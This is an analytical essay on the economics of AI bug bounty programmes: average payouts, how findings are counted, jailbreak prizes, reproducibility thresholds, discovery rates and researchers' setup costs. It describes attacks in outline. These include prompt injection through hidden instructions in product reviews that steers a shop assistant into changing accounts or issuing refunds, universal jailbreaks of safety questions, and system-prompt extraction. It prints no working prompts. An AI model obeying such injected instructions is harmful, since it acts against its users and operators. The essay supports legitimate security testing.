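The overall average has barely moved since. HackerOne calls the $1,090 average in its 2025 report a 4% increase, although it is lower than the figure in the previous edition. HackerOne may have revised the earlier number or changed its method. For the year to June 2026, HackerOne (2026) reports $89.1 million in payments and 92,194 valid reports, or about $966 per report, compared with $954 the year before. These figures are lower than the published $1,090, probably because some valid reports earn no money. Total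 payments are growing faster than the average payment. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), Kara Sprague says payouts in the first half of 2026 were 26% higher than a year earlier.

AI payments seem to have risen more than the average. According to HackerOne's 2025 report, valid AI reports increased by 210% and rewards for them by 339%, so the average reward per AI report rose by about 42%. Safety issues made up 55% of AI reports in the 2024 edition. Weighting the two 2024 averages accordingly gives about $531 per AI finding. A 42% increase would bring that to about $750, still well below $1,090.

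Part of the increase came from a shift towards security findings, which made up 65% of the growth. At the 2024 averages, that shift alone would have raised the average by only about 7%. The rest must come from more serious findings, higher payments for findings of the same severity, or both.

The $750 estimate is fragile because HackerOne's editions are hard to reconcile. According to the 2025 report, the number of programmes with AI in scope grew by 270% in a year, whereas Sprague says it doubled in two years. Unless many programmes dropped AI in between, HackerOne must be counting differently.

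AI researchers may find their payments less discouraging when compared with those for particular web flaws than with the overall web average. Each average below is the total rewards for a type of flaw divided by the number of valid reports, using figures from the 2025 report.

| Type of flaw | Average per valid report |
|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | $445 |
| Information disclosure | $584 |
| Cross-site scripting | $635 |
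| Access to another user's records by changing an identifier | $1,265 |
| Making a server send requests for the attacker | $1,851 |

The $689 cited earlier for AI security findings is slightly above the averages for cross-site scripting and information disclosure, two of the most common web flaws. An AI assistant that leaks minor internal details is fairly close to information disclosure. If it reveals a stranger's order, the better comparison is the $1,265 flaw, in which a user changes a number in a web address or request and sees someone else's records.

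HackerOne's base minimum of $5,000 for a critical AI finding is no higher than the median payment for a critical web finding in five of the seven industries it lists. In the year to June 2025, that median was $5,000 in financial services and in retail, $6,500 in government, $9,000 in internet services and $60,000 in cryptocurrency. It was $3,000 in both computer software and telecommunications.

### Explanations for the differences

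AI findings can earn less on average even where the bounty table is generous, because the average depends on the share of findings that are serious. In the 2024 report, 27% of valid findings across HackerOne's platform were high or critical. A programme that uses the base AI table and receives 5% critical, 22% high, 38% medium and 35% low findings pays an average of $1,045 per finding. At the same prices, a split of 1%, 9%, 35% and 55% lowers the average to about $603.

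Safety findings probably lower the AI average in this way. HackerOne attributes their lower payments to a lower barrier to entry, meaning that a valid report is easier to produce. That fits the break-even formula, but it doesn't explain why AI security findings also earned less than average. The most likely reason is that a larger share of them were minor flaws, but newer programmes with small budgets would produce the same result.

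The novelty of AI systems doesn't clearly justify a premium. Researchers have had less time to develop techniques for these systems, which may lengthen a search. But new kinds of products have also been tested less, and Bugcrowd's prices are lowest for untested assets because easy flaws remain. Google's novelty bonus avoids this problem by rewarding new techniques instead of new types of targets.

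Any value that novelty adds to a finding declines over time. Sprague expects routine medium-severity findings to earn less as automated tools make them easy to find, while findings that take deeper investigation may earn the same or more. Her argument is about bugs in general, but it should apply to AI findings that follow a known method, such as getting a chatbot to reveal its instructions. She also notes that more competition lowers a researcher's chance of being first even if the advertised bounty stays the same, so many searches for routine findings may stop being worthwhile.

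Marketing can also raise payments. Bugcrowd's pricing model suggests that an organisation may increase them to advertise how mature its security is. Google's *Our Rewards Philosophy*, however, states that rewards depend only on security impact, not on publicity, and that Google adjusts them as some targets become harder to attack. Google's AI table is consistent with that, since its payments are equal to or lower than those in the general table in most comparisons. Marketing is a better explanation for large maximums, which attract publicity immediately and cost nothing until somebody qualifies, than for HackerOne's minimums.

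The best argument for a real AI premium is that researchers with the right skills are scarce. In HackerOne's 2024 survey, nearly 10% of researchers specialised in AI, compared with 88% in web applications. The share working on AI reached 19% in 2025. HackerOne (2025) counted 1,121 customer programmes that had AI in scope or had received a valid AI report, more than half of the roughly 1,950 on the platform. With demand growing faster than supply, AI specialists could reasonably expect better offers, and the estimated 42% rise in the average AI payment is consistent with that.

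Not all AI findings require scarce expertise. Ilana Arbisser, who leads technical work on AI safety at Snap, told HackerOne she was surprised that many researchers got around the company's safety filters through creativity and persistence, without knowing much about AI. The shortage is also likely to ease, since 85% of the researchers in HackerOne's 2026 survey said they were building their AI skills. An organisation that pays extra for scarce expertise should therefore do so for high and critical findings, where a beginner's persistence is less likely to be enough, and review the amounts as more specialists arrive.

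## What counts as one payable AI finding

Payments per finding are comparable only if programmes count findings in the same way. This is rarely a problem with ordinary software, because engineers can usually trace a flaw to a piece of code and repair it. But in a language model, thousands of differently worded prompts may exploit a single weakness, and any one of them may work only some of the time.

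Suppose the online shop's assistant reads product reviews before it answers, and follows instructions hidden in them. A researcher writes 40 differently worded reviews, and each one gets the assistant to change the settings of a second test account.

| What the programme pays for | Price | Cost of the 40 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Each working prompt | $250 | $10,000 |
| One flag, payable once | $250 | $250 |
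| One high-severity flaw | $2,000 | $2,000 |

The $250 is HackerOne's example payment for a safety flag, and the $2,000 is its base minimum for a high finding. The shop has the same weakness to fix in every row, but the most expensive way of counting costs 40 times as much as the cheapest. Payments in HackerOne's higher table are only 2 to 2.7 times those in its base table.

Paying for every prompt rewards rewording, which a language model can do almost for free. In Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company reports 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023, along with reports three times as long, and links the change to researchers' use of AI. (Those figures cover its main bounty programme, not AI findings alone.)

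*The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, a tianpan.co blog post based on reasoning rather than payment data, recommends a milder version, in which a new kind of attack earns 5 to 10 times as much as a known one. If the first review earns $2,000 and the other 39 earn $200 each, the total is still $9,800, so a programme that pays for variants needs a cap.

### Root causes and consequences

A programme that pays by root cause pays once for the underlying defect, however many prompts trigger it. In the shop's case, the defect is that the assistant treats a review as a source of instructions. Two reports are duplicates if one repair would resolve both. This gives researchers a reason to identify the defect instead of collecting prompts that trigger it. OpenAI partly follows this approach for flaws outside the categories its safety programme lists, which it may reward if the reports include "actionable,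 discrete remediation steps".

Researchers can't see inside the system to find the root cause, and the programme may not know it either. If a new filter blocks 30 of the 40 reviews, it is unclear whether the other ten come from the old flaw or a new one. A programme can also define a root cause so broadly, for example as "the model follows instructions it finds in text", that nearly every later prompt injection is a duplicate of the first. A fairer rule would treat a report as a duplicate only if the repair already made or planned for the earlier report also stops the new attack. Researchers could then check the decision themselves once the repair is live.

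The alternative is to pay for what the researcher shows an attacker could do. Under the rules Google published for AI products in 2023, extracting a system prompt counted only if the prompt contained sensitive information, and tampering with a model's training data counted only if the resulting output changed a victim's account or data. Paying this way gives researchers a reason to follow an attack through to real harm, whereas tianpan.co warns that paying only for the separate steps teaches them to stop at the first one. Following through takes longer, and it can be dangerous on a live system. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* notes that OpenAI lets researchers attack only their own test accounts.

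Consequences are a poor way to identify duplicates, though. Two unrelated flaws may both reveal a stranger's order, and each needs its own repair. One flaw may also have several consequences. If eight of the 40 reviews also revealed another customer's delivery date, a medium finding, the shop would owe $2,750 if it paid per consequence but $2,000 if it paid per root cause. It is sensible to pay once per root cause and base the amount on the worst demonstrated consequence.

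### Flags

The root cause of a safety finding is often hard to identify. HackerOne avoids this problem by using flags, which means it pays for the forbidden result itself, with a fixed amount for each severity level. The result is quick to check, because anyone can see whether a picture contains blood without knowing why the model drew it.

HackerOne doesn't say how many times a flag can pay out. If only the first person to reach it is paid, 40 prompts cost $250. If every different method earns the payment, or 40 researchers can each claim the flag once, the cost is $10,000. HackerOne uses flags because many methods can trigger the same issue, but that reason is compatible with any of these rules. A programme should state its own rule, for example that the first claim closes the flag and a fix reopens it. Without the reopening, nobody outside the programme has a financial reason to test whether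 the fix works.

Flags encourage researchers to look for the quickest way to reach a listed result. At $60 an hour and a 25% chance of success, a $250 flag covers about one hour of searching. That may be enough for someone to try a few inventive prompts, but not to study why a filter fails. Flags also give researchers no reason to look for harmful results missing from the list.

### Universal jailbreaks

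A universal jailbreak is one technique that reliably gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. To pay for one, a programme needs a fixed set of questions. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), a single prompt had to get GPT-5 to answer all ten biological and chemical safety questions, starting from a clean chat and without setting off moderation. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt to do this, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts.

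Both prizes were for the same ten answers, so the extra $15,000 was for getting them all with one technique. The difference makes sense because such a technique would probably also work on dangerous questions that aren't on the list.

This unit gives researchers little reason to submit minor variants, but it is close to all-or-nothing. If a technique has an independent 90% chance of getting each answer, it will answer all ten questions on a single pass only 35% of the time. With five questions, it will succeed 59% of the time. The break-even reward therefore depends as much on the number of questions as on their difficulty. OpenAI said it might pay smaller awards for partial wins at its discretion, so researchers couldn't count on them.

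The rule on duplicates was also strict. The prize went to the first universal jailbreak, so a second one that used an entirely different method might have earned nothing, even though OpenAI would have needed to fix it too.

OpenAI (2026) turned a later version of this challenge into a continuing private programme on 9 July 2026 and raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. For the base-case search costing $1,200, the increase lowers the chance of success a researcher needs to break even from 4.8% to 2.4%. The new amount applied to both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, but the announcement doesn't say whether one technique that defeats both models earns the reward twice. Any programme that covers successive models needs a rule for this.

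### How often an attack has to work

Ordinary software flaws usually work every time, so a programme can ask for steps that reproduce them. But language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Google found in its first year of AI bounties that even a well-written report with a clear video sometimes wasn't enough to reproduce the issue. Closely related models responded differently, and an issue could vanish and return as training changed. When an attack failed, staff couldn't tell whether they had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the attack worked only about once in a hundred tries.

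Attacks that rarely succeed are expensive to check. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing an attack work once, a checker needs 5 tries if it succeeds half the time, 36 if it succeeds 8% of the time, and 299 if it succeeds 1% of the time. At two minutes a try and $60 an hour, that comes to $10, $72 and $598. At the 1% success rate, checking a $250 flag would cost more than twice the reward.

An attack that rarely succeeds can still do a lot of damage. A malicious web page that hijacks 8% of the AI agents that read it would hijack about 80 of the first 1,000. tianpan.co similarly estimates 80,000 unauthorised transfers a day from an agent that makes a million tool calls. That figure is too high because it assumes that every call meets the attack and could send money.

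A post on tianpan.co proposes that researchers report a success rate over at least 20 attempts instead of meeting a pass mark. They would also supply the exact prompt, the model version and settings, and a record of one full success. An attack that worked 12 times in 50 would be reported as having a 24% success rate, which the programme could confirm or refute. This is a better basis for triage than one failed attempt by a staff member. The post also recommends paying in proportion to the success rate, which is harder to defend. An attack that works 8% of the time on a $2,000 flaw would earn $160, although an attacker who can try it 36 times will almost certainly succeed.

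### OpenAI's safety bounty and its critic

OpenAI launched its public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026. It covers AI agents that take harmful actions, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways to bypass its account controls, such as evading a ban. Reports of harmful actions outside the listed examples must show "plausible and material harm". According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, researchers can earn up to $7,500 for a consistently reproducible, high-severity issue reported with clear recommendations for addressing it, but OpenAI decides the amount.

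*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises both the 50% rule and the low payouts. Its author calls the rule "far too high of a burden" and would prefer a much lower threshold, or even a single success, arguing that a terrorist group trying to build a biological weapon would need a jailbreak to work only once.

The essay makes the rule sound broader than it is. OpenAI's announcement lists the 50% requirement only under third-party prompt injection and data theft. The terrorist example concerns a jailbreak, which this programme excludes. The essay also quotes a softer standard from the programme's detailed rules, under which OpenAI accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits" with a high impact if the researcher can show that the result is not "a one-off fluke". A damaging prompt injection that works 30% of the time would fail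 the test in the announcement but might pass the one in the rules, so OpenAI should say which applies.

The phrase about flukes suggests the best reply to the critic, that a threshold filters out chance outputs. Suppose a model produces a forbidden result 1% of the time in response to an ordinary prompt. If a single success were enough to qualify, anyone who sent that prompt 300 times would have a 95% chance of getting a result to submit without having found an attack.

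But filtering out flukes doesn't require a success rate of 50%. If the programme runs the prompt 20 more times, a fluke that occurs 1% of the time has a 1.7% chance of appearing twice or more, and about a 0.1% chance of appearing three times or more. Three successes in 20 is a rate of 15%. The reply is therefore a sound argument against accepting a single case, but the critic is right that the threshold could be much lower. The higher threshold mostly saves checking time, which is a reasonable aim for minor findings but a poor reason to reject a severe one.

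A percentage also needs a number of attempts. An attack with a true success rate of 50% has a 41% chance of succeeding fewer than 10 times in 20, and OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement how many attempts it will make.

The critic's payout figures also need some correction. The essay puts the programme's start in July 2025, eight months before the public launch. That may be the date of an earlier private version, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention one. The essay is undated, but it probably predates the reward increase of 9 July 2026, because it gives $25,000 as the reward for a biological jailbreak of GPT-5.5. The six rewards it counts may therefore have come within a little over three months of the public launch rather than over a year.

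The essay also says that payouts over the previous three months averaged $250, which it gives as the programme's minimum. A few days after the launch, Quinn reported in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that two rewards had averaged $500. If the average equals the minimum, every reward must have been the minimum, so both figures can be right only if those two rewards were paid before the three months began. If the other four rewards were $250 each, OpenAI had paid about $2,000 in total, as much as HackerOne recommends for one high-severity finding.

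The essay suggests that the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but that few people may know about the programme or OpenAI may be keeping payouts down. OpenAI may also move reports between its safety and security programmes, so some of the more serious AI findings could be counted under security. The security programme offers up to $100,000 and had rewarded 417 findings by the time of Quinn's article, with a recent average of $590.95.

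Publishing accepted and rejected reports, as the critic suggests, would help settle the question. Google will automatically disclose reports submitted on or after 1 December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more. With the same cut-off, OpenAI would disclose none of its safety findings, because they earn at most $7,500.

### Why Google doesn't pay for jailbreaks

Google gives three reasons for excluding jailbreaks: duplicates are hard to identify, a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, and a model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, which may be impossible to prevent entirely. A programme that paid for each one could therefore keep paying indefinitely.

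Google asks users to report content problems through the feedback buttons in its products instead. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain that these reports record the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. This solves much of the reproducibility problem. OpenAI once had a similar policy of directing issues with a model's content to a feedback form and paying nothing for them.

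Whether Google's AI programme excludes a finding depends on the consequence rather than the technique. SecurityWeek lists prompt injections among the exclusions, but an injection that changes a victim's account is still eligible because Google pays for that result.

Google's reasons are convincing for rude or embarrassing output but weaker for instructions that could help someone build a weapon, because that harm falls on people outside the session. A company can also use a fixed list of questions to pay for such jailbreaks without paying for every prompt, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Feedback buttons can't replace payment here, since few people will spend weeks on a difficult search for free. Google seemed to accept part of this in 2024, when it planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks and look for ways to measure their impact and identify duplicates. A grant pays researchers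 for their work even if nobody can agree on how many jailbreaks they found.

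## Prior testing and the chance of a new finding

After deciding what counts as one finding, a programme has to judge how likely a search is to produce a new one. That chance, p in the break-even formula, usually falls as people test an asset, which is the best reason for paying more once an asset is well tested. How far it falls is harder to establish. Research on ordinary software shows that findings surge after a programme opens and slow down later, but it counts reports, not the hours spent on them.

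### What prior testing means

Prior testing is the work that staff, contractors or earlier researchers have already done to find flaws in an asset. A useful description includes who did the testing, how long they spent, how skilled they were and which version they tested. "Six months in a private programme" gives only the duration. It could mean that two people spent an afternoon each, or that fifty specialists worked every week on a model the company has since replaced.

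Who did the earlier testing matters because different people find different flaws. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) analysed 25,358 valid reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, and 6,066 on Firefox. In Chromium, Google's own testers most often reported code that reads or writes outside its allotted memory, while outsiders most often reported code that uses memory after releasing it. The two groups' reports also differed in severity and in the parts of the browser affected. A month of testing by staff therefore probably leaves more for outside researchers to find than a month of testing by other outsiders.

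Prior testing is separate from hardening because testing only finds flaws, and somebody still has to fix them. Ayala and Garcia (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*, collected 6,427 bounty reports on open-source software. In AI and machine-learning projects, 49.5% of the flaws with a severity rating were still unfixed after publication, whereas other projects had fixed 99.7% of theirs. These results are preliminary, and the AI reports are more recent, so maintainers had less time to act on them. The most common flaws were also ordinary coding errors, not misbehaviour by a model. Still, the results show that an asset can be heavily tested and remain weak. Conversely, an assistant that nobody has attacked may be hard to misuse because it can only read the logged-in customer's orders.

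Known flaws that haven't been fixed lower a researcher's chance of being paid without making anyone safer. Suppose half of all searches find a flaw, but half of those flaws are already on the programme's list. Only 25% of searches then earn a reward, and an attacker can still use every flaw on the list. Higher bounties would compensate researchers for duplicate findings, but the money would be better spent on fixing the known flaws.

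### Why the chance falls

Researchers tend to find the easy flaws first. Later researchers may report duplicates of these until the organisation fixes them, and then have to look for harder ones. Both effects lower p, the chance of a new finding, and so raise the break-even reward. In the base case, halving p from 0.25 to 0.125 raises the break-even reward from $4,800 to $9,600.

That is close to HackerOne's step from $5,000 to $10,000 for a critical finding. The step is consistent with the argument, but the match doesn't show that HackerOne derived it that way, because the base-case figures and the halving of p are both assumptions. The break-even reward would be $7,200 if testing lowered p by a third and $19,200 if it lowered p by three-quarters.

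A made-up asset shows how quickly p could fall. It starts with two easy flaws, each of which a typical search has a 10% chance of finding, and five hard ones with a 1% chance each. The organisation fixes every flaw as soon as someone reports it, and a search still costs $1,200.

| Searches so far | New findings per search | Share from easy flaws | Break-even reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 80% | $4,800 |
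| 10 | 0.115 | 61% | $10,400 |
| 20 | 0.065 | 37% | $18,400 |
| 40 | 0.036 | 8% | $33,000 |
| 80 | 0.022 | under 1% | $53,500 |

The first ten searches more than halve the chance of a finding. By the eightieth, ten more searches lower it by only about 10%, because nearly all the remaining flaws are hard to find. If real assets behave like this, the chance falls most early on, and a programme that waits a year to review its bounty table may miss the drop. The required reward also soon exceeds what many organisations should be willing to pay for a flaw.

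### Discovery over a programme's life

New programmes tend to receive a burst of valid reports. Researchers find the first valid flaw within 24 hours in 77% of them, according to HackerOne's *Hacker Powered Security Report 2019*. In *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, Walshe and Simpson examined 212 programmes on HackerOne and 99 on Bugcrowd, and found that a new one can receive as many as 20 valid reports a day, compared with an average of 0.429. The delivery company Postmates paid $26,124 for 75 flaws within a week of launching its programme, or about $350 each.

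The rate of findings after the burst is less certain. In the 35 programmes examined in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, the typical number of rewarded findings per week fell in proportion to t^−0.4, where t is the time since launch. The rate therefore halves each time the programme's age grows about 5.7-fold, for example between week 4 and week 23. But Twitter's rate stayed almost constant, and the rate at the social network VKontakte peaked months after launch. Zhao, Grossklags and Liu (2015), in *An Empirical Study of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems*, also found that the number of reports fell at "a considerable number" of organisations on HackerOne.

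Sridhar and Ng estimated that, other things equal, a programme at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than one at the 25th. This is a large drop, since the median programme received four. Their coefficient implies that the two percentiles are about 20 months apart. But the result is statistically significant only when they compare each programme with its own earlier months. When they compare different programmes with one another, the same age gap is associated with about 0.4 fewer reports, which could easily be chance.

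Comparing a programme with its own past is more relevant to an organisation reviewing its bounty table than comparing old programmes with new ones, which differ in many ways besides age. But other changes on HackerOne during those months can look like effects of age. An expanding scope could hide part of the decline, and Sridhar and Ng had no measure of scope. The estimate is also fragile because Sridhar's 2019 thesis, an earlier analysis of the same questions, did not confirm that reports fall as programmes get older.

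Walshe and Simpson concluded instead that, after the initial burst, most programmes keep finding flaws at a "fairly constant rate". They also attribute this observation to Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner's *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (2013), which covered the Chrome and Firefox programmes. Earlier, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people find flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate over long periods.

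The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Walshe and Simpson base their conclusion on charts of the running total of reports for six programmes. If the rate falls as t^−0.4, it drops by only about 24% between the end of the first year and the end of the second, and by a further 15% by the end of the third. Such gradual slowing is hard to tell from a straight line on those charts. The made-up asset above shows a similar pattern, with a steep fall while the easy flaws last and a shallow one afterwards. A large rise in rewards soon after launch is therefore easier to justify than automatic increases every year.

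### Reports and researchers' effort

None of these papers measures p directly, because none records how many searches failed. If 40 searches produce 10 findings one year and 80 produce 10 the next, the rate of reports is constant but p has halved. If instead 20 searches produce 5 findings the next year, the rate has halved but p is unchanged. This second pattern could occur if researchers leave for newer programmes while there are still flaws to find.

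*Given Enough Eyeballs* suggests that researchers have good reason to leave a programme. For one researcher in one programme, the probability of reaching a kth finding falls as k^−1.85, while cumulative rewards grow only as k^1.40. The paper defines the expected payoff as the product of the two, which is proportional to k^−0.45. At the tenth finding, the expected payoff is about 35% of what it was at the first. Across all programmes, it rises slightly with each finding. But the calculation treats someone who quits after three findings the same as someone who keeps searching and never finds a fourth, so it probably exaggerates how fast the flaws run out.

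The evidence is mixed on whether new programmes draw researchers away from existing ones. In the paper's simplest regression, each programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. Sridhar and Ng found no significant effect in a larger dataset that included private programmes, although Sridhar's thesis had found one. If researchers do leave for newer programmes, a fall in reports is partly due to competition and is weak evidence that the asset has become harder to break. Higher pay might bring some of those researchers back.

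The chance of a finding can also rise without any change to the asset. Ozment found in a dissertation on the OpenBSD operating system that some discoveries depended on earlier ones. A new attack technique could likewise raise the chance of a finding in an AI system, making a year of earlier fruitless searches much less reassuring.

### Duplicates

Atefi and colleagues found that duplicates made up a steady share of Chromium reports from 2008 to 2022, at around 18.2% a year with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. The share might be expected to grow if testing uses up the easy flaws, but Google kept fixing old flaws and adding new code, so a steady share is consistent with easy flaws running out. The finding also means that a programme can be very well tested without having many duplicates.

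The time an organisation takes to fix flaws seems to matter more. The table shows how often a second person independently reported a known flaw in stable releases, which the public uses, and in development releases, which mainly testers use.

| Release | Outside reporters | Average days to fix | Flaws found again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, development | 198 | 12 | 4.3% |
| Firefox, stable | 413 | 74 | 9.3% |
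| Chromium, stable | 1,297 | 81 | 8.6% |
| Firefox, development | 285 | 103 | 12.4% |

Slower fixes are broadly associated with more rediscoveries, although four groups are too few to prove a connection. Atefi and colleagues account for the number of reporters and the time to fix, and conclude that flaws are easier to find in development releases.

They also found that rediscoveries cluster soon after the first report. The chance that someone else reports an unfixed Chromium flaw falls from about 1% on the first day to about 0.1% on the thirtieth. They infer that people find a limited pool of flaws quickly, while others may stay hidden for a long time. This is good evidence for the first step of the argument, that the easy flaws are found first.

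### Model updates and new tools

Past testing of an asset is less informative after the asset changes. In ordinary software, a change usually affects part of the code, and earlier repairs elsewhere stay in place. Retraining a model can change its behaviour everywhere, so a prompt that had stopped working may work again. Google saw this in its first year of AI bounties.

Suppose that, after 40 searches of the made-up asset, an update brings back one of its easy flaws. The number of new findings per search rises from 0.036 to 0.136, and the break-even reward falls from $33,000 to $8,800. An organisation that still paid the rate for a well-tested asset would pay far more than necessary for a flaw it had already bought. It can avoid much of this cost by saving the prompts from every past finding and running each one several times against every new version before researchers get access.

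Mozilla faces a similar problem with the nightly test versions of Firefox. Its *Bug Bounty Program Updates* (2020) explains that Mozilla's automated tests, crash reports and staff often catch a new flaw immediately, sometimes at the same time as an outside researcher. Mozilla generally still pays when its staff have found the same flaw, but it introduced a four-day grace period after each code change to avoid paying for obvious flaws it was about to catch anyway. An AI programme could adopt the same rule after a model update, provided it publishes the rule and the date of the update. Otherwise researchers may do good work in those four days and learn afterwards that they won't be paid for it.

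*Given Enough Eyeballs* recommends presenting a major update to researchers much like a new launch, possibly with a temporary increase in rewards. The announcement is a better idea than the increase. If an update makes flaws easier to find, researchers should be willing to look for them for less money than before, so extra pay is worthwhile mainly when the organisation needs them to start quickly.

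Connecting a new tool can also make a known flaw more damaging. Suppose researchers have tested the online shop's assistant for a year while it could only look up orders. They found that instructions hidden in a product review could change the tone of its answers, and the shop closed those reports as harmless and paid nothing for them. If the shop then lets the assistant issue refunds, the same trick may send money to an attacker, which would make the flaw critical.

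The year of testing is still good evidence that the shop's assistant follows hidden instructions, but it provides almost no evidence about the refund tool. The shop should reopen the reports it dismissed and treat the refund tool as a new, untested asset. The earlier testing doesn't justify cutting the critical payment while real customers are using the tool.

### Quiet programmes and private tests

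A bounty programme may receive few reports because few flaws are left, or because it pays too little for anyone to look. Google's main programme kept its rewards at much the same level from 2013 until 2024, when it tripled the highest ones. High-value findings then increased, which Wang and colleagues interpreted as "possible saturation in low-hanging fruit" alongside room for growth in high-value flaws. The lower number of high-value findings before the increase in rewards did not mean that few were left.

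A lack of findings is informative only if people have searched. If p is 25%, three searches will all fail 42% of the time, but 20 searches will all fail only 0.3% of the time. To be 95% confident that p has fallen below 12.5%, the level that would justify doubling the reward in the base case, an organisation would need 23 failed searches in a row. A programme with four active researchers is unlikely to reach that number for a long time.

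A lack of reports may mean that pay is too low to attract researchers or that few flaws remain. Raising pay may be the right response in both cases, but a modest increase could produce several serious findings in the first, while even a large one may produce nothing in the second. Temporarily raising pay for one asset can help distinguish the two, as long as the organisation counts severe findings separately, because the total number of reports depends only weakly on pay.

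Private testing causes the opposite problem, in which the organisation knows that p has fallen but researchers don't. In the model in *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, in-house work leaves outsiders fewer chances to find a flaw. Suppose contractors spend six weeks on the shop's assistant and halve p, but the shop tells no one. A researcher who still expects a 25% chance will think a $5,000 reward covers a $1,200 search. But the search brings in only $625 on average, a loss of $575. Some researchers will realise this only after several failures, and they may then avoid the shop's other assets too.

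Outsiders can still find flaws after private testing. Finifter and colleagues found that reports from the bounty programmes accounted for 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories over three years, and 24% of those in Firefox's, even though both browsers had their own security staff. An organisation can make a higher payment more credible by publishing a short summary of its private tests, with the dates, hours, version and kinds of attack tried. The summary need not describe any unfixed flaws. Without it, researchers have to trust the claim that an asset was "extensively tested", which an organisation could use to make a neglected asset sound safe.

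### What a programme could measure

Bugcrowd expects an asset to leave its untested group after a few months, but a programme can judge this better from its own records than from elapsed time. The most useful measure is the number of new valid findings per active researcher, because it comes closest to p. Active researchers must include those who searched and found nothing. Google's data for 2023 and 2024 contain 957 flaws from 487 people, or about two each, but everyone counted had found at least one. An average calculated that way can never fall below one, even when new flaws become rare. A programme that issues test accounts can instead count how many people used them.

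Suppose the shop compares two quarters of its programme (the figures are invented):

| | First quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Active researchers | 40 | 38 |
| New valid findings | 30 | 9 |
| New findings per researcher | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Duplicates | 6 | 9 |
| Duplicate share of valid reports | 17% | 50% |

New findings per researcher fell by 68%, which would roughly triple the break-even reward if each person searched for as long as before. But half of what researchers found was already on the shop's list. With duplicates included, findings per researcher fell by only 47%, which would justify a little less than double the reward. The shop should clear its backlog before deciding how much to raise the reward, because some of the researchers who reported duplicates would then find something new.

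The time since the last critical finding is easy to track but often means little. Walshe and Simpson's average programme can expect about 13 critical reports a year. If they arrive at random, three months without one would happen only about 4% of the time, so such a gap is worth noticing. In a programme that normally gets two a year, the same gap would happen about 61% of the time.

These measures apply only to the version that researchers tested. For each version of OpenBSD, Ozment compared the number of discoveries with the amount of code that developers had added or changed. An AI programme can do something similar by recording the model version in every report and keeping a dated list of changes to the model and its standing instructions, filters, data sources and tools. When one of these changes, the counts for the affected part of the system should restart from zero.

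## Setup cost and who should bear it

An organisation can't undo earlier testing that removed an asset's easy flaws, but it can often reduce the setup cost (s in the break-even formula). HackerOne recommends its higher table for assets with a complex setup, but supplying what researchers need is often cheaper than paying more for every finding.

### Kinds of setup cost

Testing an ordinary website may take no more than a browser and a free account. AI systems often require more.

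| Cost | Example | How often the researcher pays |
|---|---|---|
| Paid account | A subscription that unlocks the newest model | Monthly, however many searches they make |
| Model usage | A charge for every prompt sent through an API | At every attempt |
| Rate limits | Waiting because the system accepts 20 prompts an hour | At every attempt |
| Hardware | A device that the assistant runs on | Once |
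| Agent environment | Mailboxes, files and web pages for an AI agent to work with | Once, and again after major changes |
| Specialist knowledge | Learning how the asset retrieves documents | Once, and some of it carries over to other assets |
| Vetting and confidentiality | An application and a non-disclosure agreement | Usually once per programme |

Usage charges and rate limits continue after testing begins, but they also add to the cost of access, and the organisation can reduce the charges and raise the limits. A researcher limited to 20 prompts an hour needs 15 hours to send 300 prompts, compared with three hours at 100 an hour. They can do other work while they wait, so the delay costs less than their full hourly rate. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does not allow tools that generate substantial traffic in its public security programme, which limits how much of a search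 researchers can automate.

Some barriers are hard to price. For example, Bugcrowd warns that many researchers will refuse to test an application if they have to enter a real credit card or social security number. Vetting is easier for people with a track record. According to Bugcrowd's *Guide to Working with Hackers* (2025), researchers start in public programmes and earn their way into private and restricted ones, so an experienced researcher has already done work that a newcomer still has to do.

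Confidentiality terms are quick to sign, but they can make each finding worth less to a researcher. The agreement for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covers all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. Participants in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) may say they took part but need permission to disclose a jailbreak, even a resolved one. If publishing a finding would be worth $1,000 to a researcher, losing that right raises the break-even reward by $1,000. Paying more per finding is a good remedy because the loss recurs with each one.

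### One attempt or several

In the base case, a search costs $1,200 in time and the break-even reward is $4,800. Suppose the researcher also has to spend $1,200 on an agent environment. Someone who searches only once has $2,400 to recover, so the break-even reward doubles to $9,600. If the same environment serves four searches, each one carries only $300 of the setup cost, and the break-even reward is $6,000. With n as the number of attempts the setup serves, and c as any cost that recurs at each attempt, the formula becomes:

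R = (w × h + c + s / n) / p

| Attempts | Setup cost per attempt | Break-even reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,200 | $9,600 |
| 2 | $600 | $7,200 |
| 4 | $300 | $6,000 |
| 20 | $60 | $5,040 |

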